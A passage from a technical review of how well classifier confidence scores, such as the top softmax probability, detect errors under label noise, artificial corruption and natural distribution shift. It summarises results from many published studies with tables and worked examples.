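Centred kernel alignment was used to compare the features of clean and damaged images. The index equals 1 when the images keep the same arrangement relative to one another, and it averaged about 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for the general-purpose ones. A second measure was the correlation between how far each image's features moved and its top probability, which would be strongly negative if confidence dropped on the images that damage affects most. It was weak in both groups, at −0.07 for the satellite encoders and −0.17 for the general-purpose ones.

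ECE also tended to rise more for encoders with more rigid features. The correlation was positive for all three kinds of damage at all five severities, with a median of 0.39. However, only six of the 15 correlations were statistically significant, and all 15 came from the same encoders, so they are not independent.

The paper presents this as a hypothesis. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, had rigid features but the fewest confident errors of any encoder, so rigidity alone is not enough to cause the problem. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe. Developers of many general-purpose encoders blur or recolour training images to make the encoders robust, whereas developers of satellite encoders mostly crop, flip and mask them. A lack of cloudy training images is a less likely explanation, since the gap also appeared under blur and noise. A proper test would vary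 only the training images. The results may also differ if engineers retrain the encoders for the task instead of freezing them.

### How far artificial damage resembles real use

Artificial corruption gives researchers control that real data rarely offer. They know the correct labels, can compare each image with its undamaged version, and can increase one kind of damage at a time. A classifier that becomes badly overconfident under mild blur has a real weakness, whatever else may change after launch.

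The designers of each benchmark chose its severity levels, so severity 3 in ImageNet-C has no fixed relation to severity 3 in the satellite tests. Lehmann and colleagues even adjusted cloud opacity separately for each dataset. An average over corruptions and severities therefore depends on which ones the designers included, and is little guide to how often a deployed system will encounter them. A network may also do well because it was trained on similar corruptions, without being robust to anything else.

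These tests usually give every image in a test set the same severity, while a working system receives a mixture. This can make the top probability look less useful than it would be in practice. Suppose 900 of 1,000 satellite images are clear, with 84% accuracy, and 100 are heavily clouded, with 15% accuracy. Overall accuracy is 77.1%. Dropping the clouded images raises it to 84%, even if the top probability cannot rank errors within either group. The average top probability was lower under heavy cloud, so a threshold could achieve part of this gain. The gain cannot appear in a test set made up entirely of clouded images, or in other benchmarks that test one severity at a time, including the corrupted CIFAR-10 images that Rabanser and Papernot used.

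Natural changes can also alter several things at once, such as the camera, location and class frequencies, and may be milder than heavy artificial corruption. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, for example, a score based on flipped and rotated copies of retinal images kept an AUROC above 0.83 on images from two other datasets.

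## Experiments with wrong labels

Researchers who study label noise keep the photographs unchanged and alter some of the recorded labels, either at random or by substituting real labelling mistakes. Most alter only the training labels and test the network against correct ones.

### Training labels and when training stops

Zhao and colleagues trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR-100 after giving each training label a 30% chance of being replaced by a random one. The network was underconfident on correctly labelled test images, whereas the same network trained on clean labels was overconfident. With noisy labels, accuracy peaked early, at epoch 61, just after the researchers first cut the learning rate, so the training schedule may partly explain the timing.

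They then corrupted 30% of the labels in only half the classes. In a separate run, they kept all labels correct but removed 90% of the training images from half the classes.

| Test images from | Accuracy | Average top probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with 30% noise | 0.689 | 0.627 | −0.062 |
| Clean classes in the same run | 0.768 | 0.781 | +0.013 |
| Classes with a tenth of the images | 0.396 | 0.728 | +0.332 |
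| Full-size classes in the same run | 0.841 | 0.909 | +0.068 |

A single threshold sends away more answers on the noisy classes than their accuracy warrants and keeps too many on the small ones. The second half of the table also shows that deleting every suspect training example is risky, because a class that loses most of its images can end up badly overconfident.

One temperature for the whole network can't raise confidence in some classes while lowering it in others. Zhao and colleagues therefore fitted a separate temperature for each predicted class, using clean validation labels. In the run with half the classes noisy, this reduced ECE from 0.038 to 0.032, while a single temperature reduced it only to 0.036. The benefit was larger on CIFAR-10, where ECE was 0.065 without scaling, 0.037 with one temperature and 0.012 with one per class. CIFAR-100 has only 50 validation images per class,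 which is very little data for fitting 100 temperatures.

Feng and colleagues trained well past the early peak in accuracy and found the opposite kind of miscalibration: their networks ended up extremely overconfident.

As theory predicts, the difference in stopping time explains the apparent conflict between these findings. A network learns patterns shared by many examples before it learns isolated wrong labels. In that first phase, it spreads its probability over several classes because similar images carry conflicting labels, so its confidence is lower than its accuracy. The gap grows with the noise rate and is largest around the time the network starts to fit the wrong labels. Accuracy then falls while confidence rises, so the two averages must cross at some point. A network saved at that point can look well calibrated even though the noise has already reduced its accuracy.

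Like stopping early, limiting what the network can learn is a way to avoid memorisation. Feng and colleagues froze an encoder trained on unlabelled images and trained only a linear classifier on its features. They also blended pairs of training images and corrected the loss for the noise rates. With 80% noise on CIFAR-10, this system reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for standard training. On CIFAR-100 at the same noise rate, the figures were 52.7% and 19.9%. But on Clothing1M, a set of shopping photographs with real labelling errors, the frozen system reached only 61.9%, compared with 69.0% for standard training. Retraining the encoder together with the classifier raised accuracy to 72.2%, so the frozen features were probably a poor fit for clothing.

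The noise-corrected network's accuracy also rose steadily when Feng and colleagues increased the number of noisy labels per image from one to ten. It approached the accuracy of an idealised method that discards every wrong label, and the network's ECE was markedly lower than that method's.

### Error ranking after noisy training

Routing can still work when a classifier is underconfident, as long as its scores rank inputs in the right order, but neither of these studies measures that ranking. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) come closer in *Learning to Abstain From Uninformative Data*. They mixed inputs whose labels a network can learn with inputs whose labels are random, then checked whether the top probability ranked the learnable ones higher. In one test, photographs of the house-number digits 0–4 kept their labels and those of 5–9 received random ones. In another, pictures of clothing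 kept their labels and handwritten digits received random ones.

The measure is average precision, which is 1 when every learnable input ranks above every randomly labelled one, and roughly the share of learnable inputs when the order is random. On the house numbers, the top probability scored between 0.98 and 0.99 with all the randomly labelled training images, and between 0.95 and 0.98 with a quarter of them. A method that trains a separate network to choose which inputs to answer scored slightly higher, at about 0.99 in the first case and between 0.97 and 0.99 in the second.

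The ranking got worse when both groups contained some noise and their noise levels were closer together. At the smallest difference in noise, the top probability's average precision on the house numbers was 0.955 with the full training set and 0.883 with a quarter of it. On clothing and handwritten digits it was 0.915 and 0.866, while the separate selector scored 1.000 both times.

Zhang and colleagues also measured selective risk at 50% coverage, which is enough to keep all the learnable inputs and nothing else.

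| Noise in the learnable group | Clothing: top probability | Clothing: separate selector | House numbers: top probability | House numbers: separate selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.188 | 0.186 | 0.227 | 0.217 |
| 20% | 0.293 | 0.280 | 0.324 | 0.310 |
| 30% | 0.387 | 0.376 | 0.409 | 0.391 |

The top probability's risk roughly doubles down each column, but most of that increase may come from noise in the test labels. If the test labels have the same noise as the training labels, as the set-up implies, even a perfect system would have a measured risk of about 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 at the three noise levels. Subtracting those values leaves about 0.09 for the top probability on clothing and 0.11 to 0.13 on house numbers, with no increase as the noise rises. With a quarter of the training data, the remainder is larger and grows with the noise, from 0.14 to 0.17 on clothing and from 0.20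 to 0.23 on house numbers.

These results are encouraging for the top probability, but this task is easier than finding individual errors. The random labels covered whole classes, as in the noisy cascade experiments of Jitkrittum and colleagues, so the network only had to be less confident on classes it could never learn. A score could do well on this task and still rank errors poorly within the classes the network had learned.

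Zhang and colleagues also tested financial data, where the labels are hard to predict rather than mistaken. Selecting by top probability gave a selective risk of 0.097 at 10% coverage, 0.218 at 50% and 0.327 at almost full coverage. A version of their method did better at 10% coverage (0.083) and slightly worse at 50% (0.225).

### Real labelling errors and unfamiliar inputs

People mislabel some images far more often than others, a pattern that replacing labels at random doesn't reproduce. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, compared real errors with synthetic ones at the same overall rate. They used new crowd-sourced labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and shopping-site labels for Clothing1M. For each set they made two synthetic versions, one with uniform noise and one that copied how often each class was mistaken for each of the others. They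 trained 396 classifiers and applied 20 scores to each.

Their task was to detect unfamiliar inputs, such as house numbers or satellite images shown to a CIFAR-10 network, rather than to predict errors on familiar classes. An AUROC of 1 here means that every familiar image, even a misclassified one, scores above every unfamiliar one. The table gives the top probability's AUROC for the best network trained on each set of labels.

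| Training data | Share of wrong labels | Clean labels | Real errors | Class-dependent noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority vote | 9% | 0.913 | 0.852 | 0.849 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-10, one annotator | 17% | 0.913 | 0.851 | 0.822 | 0.807 |
| CIFAR-10, worst label chosen | 40% | 0.913 | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.801 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 26% | 0.805 | 0.704 | 0.689 | 0.700 |
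| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 40% | 0.799 | 0.709 | 0.696 | 0.669 |
| Clothing1M | 38% | 0.776 | 0.660 | 0.724 | 0.739 |

AUROC dropped noticeably even when only 9% of labels were wrong. On the CIFAR datasets, real errors did less harm than synthetic ones. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that when mistakes concentrate on certain classes or kinds of image, the network can stay confident elsewhere, whereas uniform noise lowers its confidence everywhere. On Clothing1M, however, real errors harmed the top probability's performance most, so uniform noise is not always the worst case for this score.

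Much of the decline has a simple arithmetic cause. For a network with accuracy $a$ on familiar images,

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}},$$

where the two terms compare unfamiliar images with the familiar ones that the network got right and got wrong. For the top probability, the median of the second term was about 0.5: it could not tell a familiar image that the network had misclassified from an unfamiliar one. Suppose the first term stays at 0.92. If noisy training lowers accuracy from 95% to 60%, the overall AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.75, even though the score separates right answers from unfamiliar images as well as before.

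A system that sends familiar mistakes and unfamiliar images to the same specialist does not need to tell them apart, since it should accept neither. The low AUROC matters if the system sends them to different places, for example if a larger model could correct the familiar mistakes but only a person could recognise a new class. Four of the 20 scores reached a median of at least 0.6 on the second term, and all four use the network's internal features. The two of these that combine features from several layers worked well on a ResNet-18 but often did worse than chance on the other two architectures.

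Early stopping improved the detection of unfamiliar images for almost all the scores. Temperature scaling made the top probability a slightly worse detector than it was in the unmodified network, even with clean validation labels.

### Calibration labels

Wrong calibration labels can make a network's probabilities less reliable, even if the network was trained on clean data. In the doctoral thesis *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) works out how large the effect is and how to reverse it.

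Suppose a network sorts tissue images into nine classes, and 20% of the labels in its calibration set are wrong at random. In a bin of 1,000 images with an average top probability of 0.90, the network is right on 900, so it is perfectly calibrated there. Of those 900 images, 180 have a wrong label, which leaves 720 predictions that match their labels. Of the 100 images the network gets wrong, 20 have a wrong label, and on average one in eight of those labels is the class the network chose, which adds 2.5 matches. The measured accuracy is therefore 72.25%, and the network looks overconfident by almost 18 points.

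The measured accuracy $\tilde{A}$ depends on the true accuracy $A$ just as a noisy class probability depends on the true one under uniform noise. With noise rate $\rho$ and $K$ classes, solving for $A$ gives the correction:

$$A = \frac{\tilde{A} - \rho/(K-1)}{1 - \rho - \rho/(K-1)} = \frac{0.7225 - 0.025}{0.775} = 0.90.$$

Penso's method corrects the accuracy of each confidence bin, then chooses the temperature that brings confidence closest to the corrected accuracies. To use it, engineers need to know only the noise rate, not which labels are wrong.

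The same correction works for the full set of answers above a threshold. With these noise settings, a measured selective risk of 22% corresponds to a true one of about 2.6%. The correction requires a larger calibration set, because dividing by 0.775 magnifies chance variation. For the bin above, engineers would need about 3.7 times as many noisy labels as clean ones to estimate the accuracy with the same precision.

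Penso tested the method on medical images with 20% noise in the calibration labels and none in the training labels. The table shows ECE on clean test labels for a ResNet-50.

| Images | No scaling | Scaled on clean labels | Scaled on noisy labels | Scaled with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.045 | 0.014 | 0.118 | 0.013 |
| Skin lesions | 0.017 | 0.006 | 0.165 | 0.014 |
| Colon tissue | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.129 | 0.025 |

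In all three cases, ordinary temperature scaling on noisy labels was worse than no scaling. On skin lesions it raised ECE almost tenfold. The fitted temperature increased roughly in line with the noise rate, so scaling lowered confidence that had been about right. This hardly changes how the answers rank by confidence, but it can make a threshold fixed in advance reject too many of them. For example, if scaling moves the tissue bin from 0.90 to 0.72, a threshold of 0.8 rejects answers that are right nine times in ten.

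In a more realistic test, the training and calibration labels were equally noisy and the method estimated the noise rates itself. At 20% noise, accuracy on colon tissue was 84.5%, barely lower than the 85.3% with clean labels, but ordinary scaling raised ECE from 0.034 to 0.125. Correcting the scaling for the estimated noise rates gave an ECE of 0.026.

With estimated noise rates, the correction failed on the full chest X-ray set, where more than 60% of images belong to one class, "no finding". At 5% noise, its ECE was 0.129, compared with 0.057 for ordinary scaling. The correction worked well with the true rates, so Penso attributes the failure to the difficulty of estimating noise rates when classes are unbalanced.

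When noise depends on the class, the method uses a table of how often annotators record each class as each other class. It still assumes that all images of the same class are equally easy to mislabel. Suppose the 20% average noise rate combines rates of 2% on clear images and 38% on blurred ones, with true accuracies of 98% and 60%. Correcting both groups for 20% noise gives estimated accuracies of 121% for the clear images, which the method caps at 100%, and 47% for the blurred ones. The method would then fit its single temperature to targets that are too high for the clear images and too low for the blurred ones.

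### Test labels and apparent confident errors

When a network is confident in the right answer but the recorded label is wrong, the evaluation counts a confident error. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten popular datasets by flagging examples for which a network gave much more probability to another class than to the recorded one. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed each example in a random sample of those flagged. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

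By this count, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The rate was 0.15% for handwritten digits, 0.5% for CIFAR-10, and about 5.8% for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Of the 2,916 ImageNet errors, workers agreed on the suggested replacement for 1,428. They judged that another 597 images showed both the originally labeled object and the suggested one, and that 293 showed neither. They reached no majority on the remaining 598.

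Experts later reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, including 1,000 that the method had not flagged. They found label problems in 16% of the unflagged images, which would put the total for ImageNet at around 20%. But only 3.2% of the unflagged images had a clearly better single label, and in most of the other problem cases both candidate labels applied. The experts initially agreed on only 77% of all the images they reviewed, so for the rest, whether a classifier's answer counts as an error may depend on the reviewer.

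Wrong test labels distort selective risk most at low coverage, where real errors are rare. Suppose 3% of the labels in a 10,000-image test set are wrong at random, and a classifier's true error rate is 20%. At full coverage, the measured error rate is about 22.4%, which is only slightly too high. If we keep only the 1,000 most confident answers, suppose five are truly wrong. About 30 of the other 995 images have wrong labels, which brings the measured errors to about 35. The measured selective risk is then 3.5%, seven times the true 0.5%.

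This also makes good and mediocre scores look alike. If one score has a true selective risk of 0.2% and another has 0.8%, the measured values are about 3.2% and 3.8%. A test of 1,000 images could easily miss that difference, even though one true risk is four times the other.

Measured risk can also be too low, because a network may have learned the same mistakes that are in the test labels. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 ImageNet models on the images with a clear replacement label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original labels but 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, one of the smallest, moved from last to first. Part of this reversal may come from how they chose the images. They flagged them using a ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, and kept those for which people preferred the suggested label. Across the whole test set, correcting the labels left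 the ranking largely unchanged.

A quick first step is to recheck only the confident answers that disagree with their labels, which in the example means 35 images instead of 1,000. This removes most of the false errors but misses any image where the classifier and the annotator made the same mistake. Estimating how common those images are also requires checking a random sample of the confident answers that match their labels.

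## Tests on data that changed naturally

Images from a new hospital may differ in scanner, patients and diagnostic habits all at once, and no researcher controls how much each one changes. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with natural shifts like this. One is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five Dutch hospitals. A network trained on images from three of the hospitals was right on 93.2% of other images from the same slides, but on only 70.3% of images from a hospital it had never seen. On wildlife camera photographs, accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6% at new cameras, but macro F1, which counts rare species as heavily as common ones, fell from 47 to 31.

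Koh and colleagues did not test abstention themselves. They expect that a network may stay accurate on the new inputs closest to its training data while abstaining on the rest. They cite earlier studies in which abstaining improved accuracy under shift, but also evidence that abstention rates are hard to keep at the level engineers set and that confidence drifts over time.

WILDS includes only shifts that cut accuracy substantially, so it can't show how often natural shifts lower accuracy. Koh and colleagues list other shifts that made no appreciable difference, such as driving scenes from new places and Yelp reviews by new users.

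### Groups that lose when a classifier abstains

Raising the threshold on the top probability can improve average accuracy while lowering it for one group of people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets where networks tend to learn a shortcut. In the celebrity photographs of CelebA, for example, most blond people are women, so a network can partly judge hair colour by gender. The researchers grouped examples by each combination of label and shortcut attribute, such as blond men, and tracked the group with the lowest accuracy as they raised the threshold.

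| Dataset | Task | Shortcut attribute | Worst group's accuracy as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | Rises in places, falls in others |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Chest tube or other device | Rises in places, falls in others |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | Rises in places, falls in others |
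| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. On CelebA, however, higher-confidence predictions for the worst group were more likely to be wrong. On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group.

The X-ray result matters most in practice. Doctors treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so patients who have fluid but no tube may still be undiagnosed, and the classifier tends to do worst on them. However, the correlation between tube and fluid is stronger in this dataset than in real hospital records, because the researchers selected training images so that the two matched in 90% of them. Waterbirds is also partly artificial, since its images show birds pasted onto new backgrounds.

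### When a higher threshold lowers accuracy

Jones and colleagues explain the pattern with a quantity they call the margin. For two classes and a top probability $p$, they define confidence as $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at $p = 0.5$ and 1 at $p = 0.88$. The margin $M$ equals the confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A threshold $\tau$ removes every case with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, which leaves an accuracy of

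$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(M \ge \tau)}{P(M \ge \tau) + P(M \le -\tau)}.$$

Jones and colleagues prove that raising the threshold steadily increases a group's accuracy if the classifier is right on at least half of the group to begin with, and steadily decreases it otherwise. They assume that the group's margins are symmetric around their mean $\mu$ and that the logarithm of their cumulative distribution function $F$ is concave below the mean, as it is for a normal distribution.

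By symmetry, the odds that a kept answer is right are $F(2\mu - \tau)/F(-\tau)$. A higher threshold moves both points at which $F$ is evaluated left by the same distance. Once both lie below the mean, concavity makes $F$ shrink by a larger factor at the point further left. The odds therefore improve if $\mu$ is positive, because that point is in the denominator, and get worse if $\mu$ is negative, because it is in the numerator.

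The table covers three groups whose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, using a threshold of 1. The last column shows the result of choosing the same total numbers of right and wrong answers at random, regardless of group. Jones and colleagues use this as a reference for abstention that favours no group.

| Group | Share of cases | Mean margin | Accuracy, no abstention | Coverage | Accuracy of kept answers | Accuracy under the reference |
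|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 80% | 1.5 | 93% | 70% | 99% | 97% |
| Small, mostly right | 10% | 0.3 | 62% | 34% | 71% | 82% |
| Small, mostly wrong | 10% | −0.3 | 38% | 34% | 29% | 63% |
| Everyone | 100% | | 85% | 63% | 94% | 94% |

On the real datasets, the worst group also did substantially worse than under the reference, although the threshold would look successful from the bottom row alone. The proof does not cover every case, because the distribution of margins can be skewed. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the network was right on more than half of the worst group, yet that group's accuracy rose and then fell as coverage shrank.

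Closing the accuracy gap between groups before setting a threshold helped a great deal. Jones and colleagues retrained the networks to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst (a method called group DRO), and abstention then improved accuracy on the worst group in all five datasets. The method needs group labels during training, which developers often lack. Even with this method, two MultiNLI groups lost accuracy at very low coverage. Of the 20 most confident examples the researchers read from those groups, 17 had wrong labels, so labelling errors in the test data probably caused much of that drop.

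All of this can happen without a shift between training and use. A shift makes it worse if it increases the affected group's share of cases. For example, at a clinic where most patients belong to the group with the lowest accuracy, overall accuracy falls toward that group's level.

### Questions from unfamiliar text collections

A similar problem occurs when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are mixed, because the same top probability can correspond to different accuracy on each. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a language model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model answers by choosing a stretch of text from the passage, and its top probability is the one it assigns to that stretch. They tested it on mixes of half SQuAD questions and half questions from one of five other collections, which included news articles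 and trivia. The model was right on 81% of the SQuAD questions, on 40–48% of those from four of the other collections, and on 18% of those from the fifth.

The alternative to the top probability was a small error predictor, a random forest that used the model's five largest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. It was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a collection not used in the test. The table shows how many questions each method could answer at a fixed accuracy, averaged over all 20 pairings of collections.

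| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Top probability, model also trained on the extra collection | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD alone | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and the extra collection | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Oracle ceiling for the SQuAD model | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Averaging the top probability over 30 Monte Carlo dropout runs did about as well as the best error predictor, at 57.5% and 29.6%, but needed 30 times the computation.

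The top probability fell on unfamiliar questions, but not enough to reflect the drop in accuracy. Among answers with a top probability of 0.6, about 80% were right if the question came from SQuAD and about 45% if it came from elsewhere. A system that ranks both kinds together therefore accepts too many unfamiliar questions and rejects familiar ones it would have answered correctly. When the whole test came from one source, the error predictor had almost no advantage over the top probability. Part of its benefit probably came from recognising the source. Passage length differs greatly between collections, and without it the predictor's coverage at 80% accuracy dropped from 56.1% to 51.7%.

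The order reversed when training used labelled examples from the new collection. Training the model on them and using its plain top probability gave a lower average risk (an AURC of 16.4%) than training an error predictor on them (17.9%).

These coverages measure only how well the scores rank answers, because Kamath and colleagues chose each threshold using the labelled test results. An operator would have to choose it in advance. If the operator checked only SQuAD questions, answers scored 0.6 would appear to be right 80% of the time, but in an equal mix of SQuAD and other answers with that score, about 62% would be right. The accuracy figures also somewhat understate performance. In one pairing, the researchers read 100 of the error predictor's most confident mistakes and judged that 62 were valid alternatives or nearly the same stretch of text as the expected answer.

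### Medical images from other hospitals and devices

Referring doubtful cases can stop working even when accuracy barely changes. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect sight-threatening diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs from the United States, then tested them on photographs from India of different patients, taken with different equipment. They referred the cases with the highest entropy. For a single network with two classes, these are also the cases with the lowest top probability. The table shows the accuracy on the remaining cases.

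| Method | US, none referred | US, 50% referred | US, 70% referred | India, none referred | India, 50% referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 96.5% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 85.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 90.3% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| Variational inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 95.9% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 92.7% |

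The single network lost only 2.4 points of accuracy in India, but its top probability no longer helped identify its errors. A clinic that referred the 70% of Indian patients with the lowest top probability would have been no more accurate on the rest than one that referred 70% at random. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy of these methods on American images and the highest on Indian ones after 70% referral. An ensemble of three such networks did better still, at 94.0%.

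The usual test of a diagnostic classifier, its AUC for separating diseased eyes from healthy ones, did not reveal a problem. The single network's AUC was higher in India (92.2%) than in the US (87.4%), but this AUC does not measure error ranking.

In the same study, a change in disease severity caused fewer problems for referral. Band and colleagues trained networks on photographs showing at most moderate disease and tested them on severe cases from the same American collection. Accuracy rose steadily as more cases were referred. The dropout network made no errors on the remaining cases once it had referred about half, while the single network had to refer almost 70% to achieve the same result.

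In one pathology study, a tumour detector had more trouble with a less common cancer subtype than with slides from a new country. *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* (Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2022) tested a detector trained on Dutch slides on Swedish ones. Its AUC fell from 0.975 on the Dutch slides to 0.968 on the Swedish ones. Within the Swedish data, the AUC was 0.98 for ductal cancer, the most common kind, and about 0.90 for lobular cancer, which makes up roughly a tenth of cases. The researchers report that uncertainty scores flagged 70–90% of the network's mistakes, with ensembles doing slightly better. The resulting workload also depends on how many correct predictions the scores flag.

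A score that takes more compute than the top probability may be only slightly better. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026), a network's AUC on gastrointestinal images fell from 0.994 to 0.723 when the acquisition method changed. The area under the accuracy-coverage curve was 0.779 with a single network's top probability and 0.786 with the entropy of an ensemble.

### Radio transmitters on another day or at another distance

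The largest failures at high confidence come from radio fingerprinting, which identifies a transmitter by small hardware flaws that show in its signal. In *TrustAgent-RFF*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of network on each of five datasets and tested them on the same transmitters under new conditions. They also built a filter that combines the top probability with four checks, including whether the answer survives small changes to the signal and whether the signal resembles the training data. They set up the filter without labels from the new conditions.

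| Dataset | What changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error rate at top probability ≥ 0.9 | Share of these the filter kept | Error rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetSTAR | Day | 42–65% | 38–53% | 3.0% | 98% | 2.6% |
| Bluetooth | Location | 84–99% | 43–71% | 13.7% | 20% | 3.7% |
| WiSig | Day | 88–91% | 33–51% | 45.4% | 28% | 22.2% |
| LoRa | Day | 42–61% | 4–32% | 51.9% | 99% | 50.4% |
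| ORACLE | Distance | 84–93% | 9–25% | 83.9% | 51% | 83.2% |

On NetSTAR, the networks were wrong about half the time both before and after the change, yet 97% of their most confident answers were right. On ORACLE, which has 12 transmitters, most networks did little better than guessing at the new distances, so there were few right answers to pick out with any score. The error rate at a threshold of 0.9 ranged from 3% to 84%, and high accuracy before the change did not prevent high error rates after it.

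The filter does not solve the problem. On LoRa, it accepted almost every confident answer although half were wrong, so its threshold, set on the old data, had also failed. At equal coverage, it ranked errors better than the top probability did. But Liu and colleagues compared it only with the top probability and reduced versions of itself, not with ensembles, dropout or other established scores, and they trained with a single random seed. They also split the original recordings into short windows before dividing them between training and testing. Neighbouring windows from one transmission could therefore appear in both sets, which would inflate the accuracy measured before the shift and exaggerate the drop.

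### Natural and artificial shifts compared

*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) offers the most direct comparison because it tests both artificial damage and natural changes on the same four tasks. The damage included blur, noise, distortion and brightness changes. The table gives the AURC of the top probability in percent, where lower is better.

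| Task | No shift | Artificial damage | New clinic or laboratory batch | New disease subtype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | |
| Lung nodules | 6.7 | 8.2 | | 12.1 |

Natural change did more harm than the average artificial damage on chest X-rays and lung nodules, and less on cell microscopy. On skin lesions, data from a new clinic did slightly less harm than artificial damage, but unfamiliar lesion types raised the AURC to 49%, about what coin-flipping would give on a two-class task. AURC also depends on accuracy, so it is unclear from these figures how much of each rise came from worse ordering of predictions.

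No other score reliably beat the top probability. Averaging the top probability over dropout runs brought small gains on three of the four tasks. A method that trains the network to output a separate confidence value did best on data from one new skin clinic but fell behind on data from another, so a test at a single new clinic is weak evidence of how well a score will work at the next one.

Under both natural and artificial shifts, the top probability usually falls too little when accuracy falls, and results on familiar data are a poor guide to which method will keep working. The two kinds of shift differ in how accuracy and ranking decline together. Under the heaviest cloud in Lehmann and colleagues' satellite tests, accuracy fell sharply, but the top probability still ranked correct predictions above wrong ones to some extent. It no longer did so on the Indian retinal images, even though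 accuracy there hardly changed. A threshold can therefore stop working even when accuracy drops only slightly.

Few of the natural tests show which change caused the effect. Koh and colleagues gave every part of Camelyon17 equal numbers of tumour and healthy images, which rules out class frequencies, but staining, scanner and patients still vary together. Band and colleagues found that class frequencies did not explain the higher AUC in India, so cameras and patients remain possible explanations. In Bungert and colleagues' comparisons between clinics, all of these factors can vary.

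Hidden subgroups are easier to isolate because researchers can compare them within one source. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues compared results on ductal and lobular cancer, using equal numbers of tumour images from the same Swedish centre and the same healthy images for both. The hospital and the class frequencies therefore cannot explain the difference in results between the two subtypes, which would not have shown up in a pooled test of that centre (AUC 0.968).

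## Comparisons across many models and confidence scores

If the top probability misses too many errors, engineers could replace it with another confidence score. Researchers have proposed many, usually with experiments in which the new score performs best. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that these experiments were too narrow. Studies of misclassification tested scores almost entirely on data like the training set. Studies of out-of-distribution detection used only inputs from unseen classes, and their metrics gave a score credit for accepting any image from a known class, even one that the classifier got wrong.

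### One benchmark for many kinds of failure

Jaeger and colleagues ran the same tests on confidence scores from both lines of research and from work on selective prediction and uncertainty estimation. They used six image datasets, with small convolutional networks and a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet as classifiers. Six of the 23 tests had no distribution shift. The other 17 used corrupted images, new sources or subtypes of familiar classes, or images from unseen classes.

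The main rivals to the top probability were:

- The dropout average, which is the largest class probability after averaging 50 runs of Monte Carlo dropout.
- The largest logit, used without the softmax.
- ConfidNet, a second network that learns to predict the probability the classifier gives to the correct class.
- Deep Gamblers, which adds an output for abstaining and trains it with a loss modelled on betting.
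- DeVries and Taylor's method, which trains the classifier to output a separate confidence value.

The table gives the AURC of each score on the convolutional networks in percent, where lower is better.

| Score | CIFAR-100, no shift | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Wildlife, no shift | Wildlife, new cameras | Tissue, new hospital | CIFAR-10 with house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 7.0 | 28.9 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 14.3 | 42.9 |
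| Dropout average | 6.7 | 26.9 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 15.1 | 43.8 |
| Largest logit | 8.8 | 31.2 | 9.0 | 8.8 | 14.3 | 42.1 |
| ConfidNet | 7.3 | 29.0 | 14.3 | 14.4 | 13.2 | 42.7 |
| Deep Gamblers | 9.0 | 31.1 | 10.1 | 8.9 | 21.8 | 42.2 |
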